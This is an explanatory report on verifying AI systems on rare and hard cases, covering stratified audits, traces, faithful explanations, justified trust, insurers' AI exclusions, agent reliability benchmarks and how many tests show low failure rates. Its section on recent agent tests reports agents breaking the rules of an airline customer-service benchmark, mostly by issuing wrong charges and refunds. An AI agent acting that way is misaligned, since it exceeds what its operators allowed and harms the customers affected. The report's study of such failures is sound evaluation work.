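# Verifying AI outputs on rare and hard cases: auditing, traceability, explanation and tail testing

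## What does it mean to verify an AI system on rare cases?

Verifying an AI system means gathering evidence about whether it does its job correctly and how dependably. Engineers usually test the system on a few thousand cases whose right answers they already know, and report its accuracy, the share it got right. Accuracy is a good guide to how the system handles the kinds of case that make up most of the test, but a weak guide to how it handles rare kinds, because the test contains few of them and they barely affect the average. Yet mistakes on rare cases, such as an uncommon tumour or an insurance claim that fits none of the usual patterns, can do serious harm.

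### A million insurance claims

Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool to decide 1,000,000 claims a year. Most are of common types, such as a cracked windscreen or a burst pipe, but one in a hundred is of a rare type, such as landslip damage. The tool decides 98% of the common claims correctly and 80% of the rare ones.

| Claims | Number a year | Accuracy | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types | 990,000 | 98% | 19,800 |
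| Rare types | 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 97.8% | 21,800 |

Overall accuracy is an average weighted by the size of each group, so here it is 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 80% = 97.82%. If the engineers improve the tool until it also decides 98% of rare claims correctly, errors on those claims fall from 2,000 a year to 200, but overall accuracy rises by only 0.18 points, to 98%. A manager who watches only the overall figure would hardly notice this improvement, or even a complete failure on rare claims, which would still leave overall accuracy at about 97%.

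Gaps between groups in real systems can be wider than the insurer's. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. It was right on 87% of them. A clustering algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups of similar images, and accuracy ranged from 61% in the worst group to 92% in the best. Accuracy within a group can also mislead. Most images show a normal heart, so a model biased towards "normal" can score well while missing many enlarged hearts. This model found only 47% of them over the whole test. In one group, marked by high body weight and male sex, it was right 89% of the time but found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, with a margin of error from almost none to 20%. Readers can seldom detect such failures from published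 scores. Industry leaderboards for language models rarely break results down by group, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Rare, hard and edge cases

A rare case is an input of a kind that seldom occurs in use. A hard case is an input on which the system is likely to err. Rare cases are often hard because a system that learns from examples has had few of them to learn from, but a common case can be harder than a rare one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained a model to sort X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. The model did much better on metal hardware such as surgical screws, which accounted for 11% of the abnormal images, than on degenerative joint disease, which accounted for 43%. It scored 0.98 on hardware and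 0.76 on joint disease, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Rarity and difficulty are also distinct among the insurer's claims. A house hit by a falling crane is a rare claim but probably an easy one. A whiplash claim is common but hard, because only the claimant knows how much the neck hurts. The tool's error rate is ten times as high on rare types of claim, but 91% of its errors are on common types because there are so many more of those claims.

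How to improve a system on difficult cases depends on whether they are difficult because they are rare or for some other reason. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo studied this in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022). They use "hard" more narrowly, for cases that are ambiguous in themselves, such as a vehicle almost wholly hidden behind another. They argue that more training data of that kind would not help, because the information is missing from the scene. The detector does badly on rare objects, however, because it was trained on too few examples. The team picked out objects unlike most of the training data, had people label them and retrained the detector, which then did 31% better on rare objects. By the same reasoning, an insurer could improve its landslip decisions by collecting old landslip claims, while the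 whiplash claims may need a medical report.

An edge case is an input at or beyond the limits of the conditions the system was built and tested for. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition even within its own field. It favours one that makes rarity relative to scale, so that a situation counts if it will occur often enough across a whole fleet to be a problem. At the insurer's scale, a type of claim that turns up once in 100,000 will still arrive about ten times a year. But an input can be common and still fall outside what a system was designed for. The paper gives the example of e-scooters, which could be an edge case for a driving system when they first appeared, however many of them there were. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) makes a related statistical distinction between atypical examples, which belong to the thinly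 populated part of the distribution the data come from, and outliers, which come from outside it. If the insurer's tool dates from before anyone insured delivery drones, a drone claim is an edge case, and it stays one even if such claims become common.

A system's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs it meets in real use, and the tail of any distribution is its low-probability part. The insurer's rare claims form a tail of inputs. There is also a tail of outcomes, because a language model produces its text partly by chance and can, very rarely, give a bizarre output for an ordinary input. Dorman and Gillman (2026) study such events in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* and describe them as far from typical but highly significant. A test suite of unusual claims could miss them entirely, since the same windscreen claim might go through correctly thousands of times and then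 fail.

### How often and how bad

The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system ends in a specified failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. If failure means any wrong decision, the insurer's failure rate is about 2.2%. Suppose the insurer also defines a serious error, such as refusing a valid claim from a family whose house has burned down, and such errors occur once in 10,000 claims, or 100 times a year. Eliminating these errors would raise overall accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

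Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens, and accuracy doesn't measure it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file the same. The standard remedy is to calculate risk, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the average severity of the failures that occur. For the insurer, the 100 serious errors do more total harm than the other 21,700 if a serious error is, on average, more than 217 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That is plausible when a serious error leaves a family without a home.

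The product can mislead when a few failures are much more severe than the rest. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, are benign and a few are catastrophic. The average severity then depends on a handful of events, and a modest sample of failures may contain none of them. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a respectable average.

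A model can also perform worst on cases that are both less common and more dangerous. In a second experiment, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its overall score was 0.87. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and the model scored 0.94 on those but only 0.77 on the rest. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the model was weakest on the patients who most needed the diagnosis.

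### One output, or the system that produces it

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows the model scores 90% on algebra tests. Should he believe this answer?

The 90% is a fact about the system. Formally, a system is α-correct if its probability of giving a correct output is at least α for an input drawn at random from a given distribution. The figure therefore changes when the mix of inputs does. If a wet winter raised the insurer's rare types from 1% of claims to 10%, accuracy would drop from 97.8% to 96.2% with no change to the tool. No one knows the mix exactly, either. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that the distribution of real driving conditions for self-driving cars is never fully known, so any measured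 failure rate only approximates the real one.

An employee with one landslip claim can look up the 80% figure for rare types, which is a better guide than 97.8%, and still not know whether this decision is right. Verifying the output requires a check on the decision itself. Amit and colleagues define such a check by its soundness, meaning that for every input and every wrong output, the probability that the checker accepts is at most some small number s. The definition doesn't depend on how often an input occurs, so the guarantee is as strong for the rarest input as for the most common. But someone has to be able to write the checker, which is possible for many mathematical problems and much less obviously possible for deciding whether a landslip was the policyholder's own fault.

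An insurer that confirms one landslip decision learns almost nothing about the system's decisions on the other 9,999 rare claims. It needs evidence about the system to decide whether to use it, and evidence about each output to decide whether to act on it. Evidence about the system goes out of date when an organisation changes the model, the instructions or the connected software, so Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after each change. The system can do some of the checking itself by abstaining, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count a well-judged abstention as a success.

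### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the tool refuses a landslip claim and the customer complains. Four kinds of evidence bear on the complaint.

Tail testing means running the system on many rare or hard cases and counting the failures to estimate how often it wrongly refuses claims like this one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a test yields a valid failure rate only if its cases are a random sample of real use, which haphazard testing does not produce. Cases that engineers pick for their difficulty help find failures, but they will overstate the everyday failure rate. Establishing a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 also takes a great many tests.

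An output audit is a planned check of a sample of outputs against a standard of correctness, and it can show whether past refusals were right. A plain random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about ten rare ones. Auditors can include more rare cases by using stratified sampling, in which they sample separately from defined groups of cases and then weight the results by group size. Some auditors use a judge model, which is an AI model that grades the outputs of an AI system. Every checker makes mistakes, which are measured by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real errors it flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs it passes.

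The trace is the linked record of inputs, versions, steps and approvals that led to one output, and it can show what happened to this particular customer. It might show that the tool had read last year's policy wording. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such logs as potentially critical, and cite the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose failures were very difficult to demonstrate conclusively. Even a complete trace may not show whether the refusal was correct.

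The customer will also want to know why the system produced its output. An explanation can answer that only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the output, not just a plausible one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case. Researchers still cannot measure faithfulness directly. They rely on indirect tests whose results can vary between tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports.

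### Trust and justified trust

Trust is an attitude of the person relying on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by making the system worse and seeing whether people trust it less. If users trust a tool because of its polished interface, their trust won't fall if its predictions get worse, so it is unwarranted even when the tool is good. The same causal criterion appears in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the term "justified trust" and describes assurance, the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, as the way to build it.

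Suppose the insurer's staff trust the tool with landslip claims because its overall accuracy is 97.8%. If its accuracy on rare claim types fell from 80% to 50%, its overall accuracy would fall only to 97.5%, and the staff would go on trusting it. Their trust in its decisions on rare claims therefore fails the test. It is unjustified even at 80% accuracy, because it is based on a figure that those decisions hardly affect.

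When the stakes are high, engineers justify trust in a system with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this argument as a hierarchy in which a top claim, such as "serious errors occur no more than once in 10,000 claims", rests on smaller claims, which rest on tests or other observations. This structure lets a critic challenge a particular step.

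Distrust can also be warranted or unwarranted. Jacovi and Miller call it warranted when it comes from the system's inability to do what the user needs. An insurer has warranted distrust if it keeps the tool away from landslip claims because the tool gets a fifth of the rare types wrong. If the reason is a news story about another company's chatbot, the distrust is unwarranted, even if it turns out to be correct, because the tool's performance did not cause it.

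## Why do organisations doubt AI on rare and hard cases, and are they right?

Organisations often name inaccuracy among their chief worries about AI, but none of the surveys below covered rare or hard cases separately. It is therefore unclear whether respondents had those cases in mind or were simply tired of correcting routine mistakes. The technical evidence suggests that organisations are right not to assume that high average accuracy carries over to rare cases. Many organisations, however, have not measured whether a person would do better on those cases.

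### What the surveys asked

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% of businesses were using AI. Among the 700 AI users in the sample, 67% reported significant human input or checking of AI outputs, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. These figures may overstate the checking, because adding to an AI's draft also counts as input. In 100 longer interviews, most businesses said staff always reviewed outputs, but only a few had a set procedure. The person who had used the tool was usually responsible for checking its outputs.

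Firms often raised accuracy in those interviews, particularly smaller ones. But most businesses said their concerns had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. The obstacle they named most often in the main survey was that they had not identified a use for it (71%).

Small firms appear more doubtful in figures from the polling company YouGov. Of the small and medium-sized UK businesses that use conventional software, 65% named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier to adopting AI, and 51% named data security and privacy. YouGov's article gives neither the sample size nor the dates of the survey. Only 5% of decision-makers at such firms used AI extensively and 29% used it in a limited way, so many respondents were probably judging tools they had little experience with. Such doubt may be unwarranted under Jacovi and Miller's causal test.

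Experience plays a larger part in the doubts reported in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an AI interviewer question 80,508 Claude users during one week of December 2025 and then used Claude to sort the answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Across all the interviews, 37% of people said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it happen. People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised AI's effect on decisions at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefit to their decisions. All the respondents were individuals who still used Claude, so the results are weak evidence about organisations, or about people who gave up on it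 after bad results.

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. Of these, 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity, while only about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident. The fear may exceed the harm, but organisations can report only the incidents they notice, and a wrong answer on an unusual case is easy to miss because few staff know what the right answer looks like.

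Doubt has not stopped companies from expanding their use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger McKinsey survey, of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those whose organisations used AI, 44% said it was scaling across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (Semafor, 2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that AI agents played some part in decisions at their organisation. About three-quarters trusted generative AI in general, but only 66% trusted agents. One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it, in which case the worry would be more about severe mistakes than about rare cases.

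### How engineers act on the doubt

How engineers build AI systems is better evidence of what they doubt than a list of their worries. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results concern the 86 survey responses about agents in pilot or full use. The largest group of practitioners, 38%, put core technical performance first, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle growth. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%.

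The teams manage unreliability mostly by limiting what the agent may do. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed gave their agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan its own. One team's agent investigates faults in a live computer system but can only write reports for engineers, who make any changes.

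People also do much of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said that experts, operators or users validated the outputs, 52% used a judge model and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could tick several methods, so the 74% shows only how many use human evaluation, although the paper's abstract says they depend "primarily" on it. With 31 answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

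One of the interviewed teams works on a problem similar to the insurer's. Its agent helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval for treatment by looking up the patient's cover, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks. A judge model scores its confidence in each output, and experts review the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest. The team learns whether a decision was right only later, from financial losses or delays to a patient's approval. It also had no public data to test on, and collecting and labelling its own took months.

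Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one and compare the results. These methods can easily miss a change that affects only rare cases. Suppose the insurer sends 5,000 claims to its current tool and 5,000 to a new version that decides only 60% of rare claims correctly, down from 80%. Each batch contains about 50 rare claims, so the new version makes about ten more errors than the usual 109. Two such batches often differ by that much by chance, so the insurer could adopt the worse version without knowing it.

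Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied only systems that had reached users, so their sample leaves out projects that companies abandoned because of unreliability. They found many of their participants through their own professional networks and interviewed teams mainly in the Americas. Like the opinion surveys, the study gives no separate results for rare cases. It does show that many experienced builders do not trust an agent to run for long without a person checking it.

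### Why liability insurers exclude AI

Some business insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do this, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, then issued three forms excluding generative AI, dated January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. One form removes cover for all of these where they arise out of generative AI, and the other two remove parts of that cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Insurers can choose whether to use the forms, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll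 Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Berkley's own exclusion goes further. It applies to policies covering professional mistakes and company directors' decisions, and it removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Verisk's forms would probably not affect a lawsuit over a wrongly refused landslip claim, which involves no injury or libel, but under Berkley's wording the claims insurer would have to pay for that lawsuit itself.

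It is hard to tell how many policies contain these exclusions. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026), an opinion column, says state regulators have approved more than 80% of exclusion requests, but approval only gives insurers the option. When Insurance Journal asked in July 2026, the Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most insurers' policies did not mention AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

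The insurers are responding more to uncertainty than to a measured failure rate. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes the head of European cyber insurance at Mosaic, which declines to cover large language models, calling AI outputs "too much of a black box". Insurers also fear correlated losses, which Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports as a leading concern. Insurance works by pooling losses that seldom happen together, but copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake.

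Suppose a wet winter brings 1,000 landslip claims, and each decision has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, as they might roughly be among many human claims handlers, the number of errors will almost always be between 160 and 240. Now suppose an AI tool has a 20% chance of misapplying the landslip clause and getting every claim wrong. The expected number of errors is still 200, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. If a supplier has sold the same tool to ten insurers, all ten may get their landslip claims wrong at the same time. An underwriter could reasonably refuse this risk without believing the tool is less accurate than a person.

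Other insurers think they can price the risk. The start-up Armilla, working with Lloyd's of London, and the reinsurer Munich Re sell policies specifically for AI, according to National Law Review. Insurers are also keen users of AI. In a McKinsey survey described by Tinkoff and colleagues, respondents in insurance were among the most likely to expect their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year, although only 42 of them answered the question.

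### Why training favours common cases

There is a mathematical reason to expect AI to do worse on rare cases. Engineers usually train a model by adjusting it to reduce its average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. If the training data have the same mix as the insurer's claims, then

average loss = 0.99 × (loss on common claims) + 0.01 × (loss on rare claims).

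A small improvement on common claims can therefore outweigh a large deterioration on rare ones. Suppose an adjustment would cut the error rate on common claims from 2% to 1.9% and raise it on rare claims from 20% to 25%. The insurer would have 990 fewer errors on common claims and 500 more on rare ones, a net reduction of 490. A training method that counts every error equally would make this adjustment, and any other that raised the error rate on rare claims by less than 99 times as much as it lowered the rate on common ones. Training methods usually minimise an average loss rather than a count of errors, but the average also gives every claim equal weight.

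A very large model may not face this trade-off, because it can fit both the common and the rare examples in its training data, but it still has fewer rare examples to learn from. If the insurer's 10,000 rare claims fall into 50 types, a year's data contain about 200 of each, and the model may learn details of those 200 that do not apply to the next claim of that type. Similarly, a language model has few chances to learn a fact that appears in only a handful of documents, and learning it improves the model's predictions only slightly on average.

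Engineers can counteract both effects by giving rare groups more weight in the average or by collecting more examples of them, as Jiang and colleagues did for rare objects on the road. But they have to know what the groups are, and they may not if a single label covers several kinds of case on which the model performs differently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. Their label "collapsed lung", for example, covered both patients already treated with a chest drain and untreated patients. A drain may be easier to see than the collapse itself, so a model could reduce its average loss by learning to look for drains. That would explain why their model did worse on untreated patients.

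Many organisations cannot adjust a model's training. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed used a ready-made model without training it further. These teams chose the instructions and the surrounding software, but another company had already chosen the mix of training data.

Published results only partly fit this explanation. Bissoto and colleagues grouped their chest X-rays by similarity, not rarity, and in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' bone X-rays the rarer abnormality was the easier one. Both studies also concern image classifiers, and the size of the gap in a medical image model is a poor guide to the gap in a language model that reads insurance claims. An organisation therefore has good reason to suspect that its tool does worse on rare cases, but needs its own measurements to know by how much.

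### What tests of recent agents found

Higher average accuracy might in time remove the problem, if models became good enough even on the groups they handle worst. Rabanser and colleagues tested part of this idea by checking whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds.

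The team calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Measures | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Repeated each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Introduced each disturbance and compared accuracy with the normal level |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Had the agent rate its own confidence after each task |
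| Safety | Share of runs without a rule violation, severity of violations | Had a judge model read the record of each run |

Reliability, measured by how consistent outcomes are, can differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because in either case a user knows what to expect. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three score 0.04. If an insurer's tool correctly approved a claim on four runs and refused it on the fifth, its success rate would be 80%, but whether the customer was paid would depend on the run.

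Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents performed well despite technical faults and changed data formats, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. This sensitivity to wording could matter for unusual claims if customers describe them in unusual ways.

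Some findings weaken the case for doubt. The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Newer models were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Errors in the test had made agents look worse than they were. Earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, accuracy rose significantly and calibration improved.

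A tool can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on rare cases. Suppose the insurer's tool reported 97.8% confidence in every decision. Over all claims it would be almost perfectly calibrated, since it is right 97.8% of the time. On rare claims it would be overconfident by 18 percentage points. Its confidence would also be useless for deciding which claims to pass to a person, because that requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than their predecessors.

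GAIA has three levels of difficulty, so it gives some evidence about hard cases. Calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on harder tasks, although models varied a great deal. Resistance to disturbances was not clearly related to difficulty. Neither GAIA nor τ-bench groups its tasks by rarity, so the study cannot show whether accuracy on rare cases has risen with average accuracy. Each model made 130 ordinary attempts at τ-bench tasks (five runs of 26 tasks), far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

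Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks with one software set-up for each, other measures could give different results, and the model that judged safety makes mistakes. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the supplier allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The study is good evidence that reliability did not automatically keep pace with accuracy up to mid-2026, but it cannot show how reliable today's best models are.

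### Would a person do better?

An organisation that keeps AI away from rare cases usually gives them to people, who also have little experience of them. If 500 claims handlers shared the insurer's million claims a year, each would decide 2,000, including about 20 of rare types. A handler would see a type that arises once in 100,000 claims about once every 50 years. People can consult a colleague or reread the policy, and a specialist who received all the landslip claims would soon have plenty of practice. But a handler who has never seen a landslip claim may well decide their first one wrongly, and people who review an AI's decisions also miss errors.

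Few organisations seem to have carefully compared AI with the alternatives. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 39% of the deployed systems had been compared with other software or with people doing the work, and 26% of respondents said that no meaningful baseline existed. Among the practitioners who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. But they had built the agents themselves, and most had done so to raise productivity, so their preference may reflect speed more than accuracy on hard cases.

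The answer also depends on what the AI is for. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working without supervision. By that reasoning, an insurer could let the AI draft decisions on landslip claims well before letting it send them, as long as the person reading the drafts knows enough to correct them.

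The insurer's decision depends on how well its staff handle rare claims. The tool gets 80% of them right. If the staff would get 90% right, giving them all 10,000 rare claims would prevent 1,000 errors a year. If they would get only 75% right, doing so would add 500 errors, and the insurer would leave its customers worse off by acting on its distrust of the tool, even though the tool's weakness is real. Errors also differ in severity, so staff who made more errors overall might still be the better choice if they rarely refused a valid claim from a family that had lost its home.

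## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

An insurer that wants to show its tool makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 decisions needs to run about 30,000 tests without a serious error. A target ten times as strict requires ten times as many tests, and the strictest targets require more tests than it is feasible to run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it is used, whatever happened on earlier uses. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* tests pass, engineers can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely. They usually take "unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%, so the upper limit on the failure rate is the *p* that solves

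(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit holds with 95% confidence, which means a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what the engineers knew before testing.

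The insurer's target is 1 in 10,000, and 3/*n* falls to that level when *n* is 30,000. If a manager checks only 1,000 random decisions and finds no serious errors, the upper limit is 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 serious errors a year. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a check of this size would find no serious errors about 90% of the time, since 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905. Even a tool that made ten times as many serious errors would pass the check 37% of the time.

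If one serious error turns up, the insurer can still meet the target with a longer test. The limit then comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Serious errors found | Tests needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 30,000 tests, finds an error and continues to 47,400, it has given the tool two chances to pass. A tool with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

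A tool that is better than the target can still fail the test. If it makes a serious error once in 20,000 decisions, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without one. At one error in 100,000, the chance of passing is 74%, and it rises to 92% if the insurer instead plans 47,400 tests and allows one error.

These figures are for all claims together. A random sample of 30,000 would include only about 300 claims of rare types, so finding no serious errors would show only that the serious-error rate on rare claims is at most 1%, or 100 errors a year. To show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for the rare types alone, the insurer would need to test 30,000 rare claims, which take three years to arrive. Some sampling methods need fewer tests because they concentrate on the inputs most likely to fail.

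### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

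By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take three billion hours of operation without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

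Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by estimating how long a program will keep running after a period without failures. If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it must run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

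Engineers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix faults, but the improvement slows because frequent faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the results of debugging six programs to the reliability an aircraft needs, and estimated that finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

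Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other versions are more likely to fail too. Pan and colleagues report the same pattern in AI agents built on one model, so an insurer that ran three copies of its tool could not multiply their failure rates to calculate how often they would fail together.

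The insurer's target is much easier than an airliner's, and the insurer also benefits from an exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A claims tool is one of these, since it could probably process 30,000 old claims in a night or two. But someone has to decide whether each answer is right. If an expert took 20 minutes per claim, checking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work.

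### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile counts as a test, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

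That figure assumes no deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a car's death rate to within 20%. The random variation in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*, and a 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. The margin is 20% of the count when 1.96/√*x* = 0.2, so *x* is about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

The hardest question was how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

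| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

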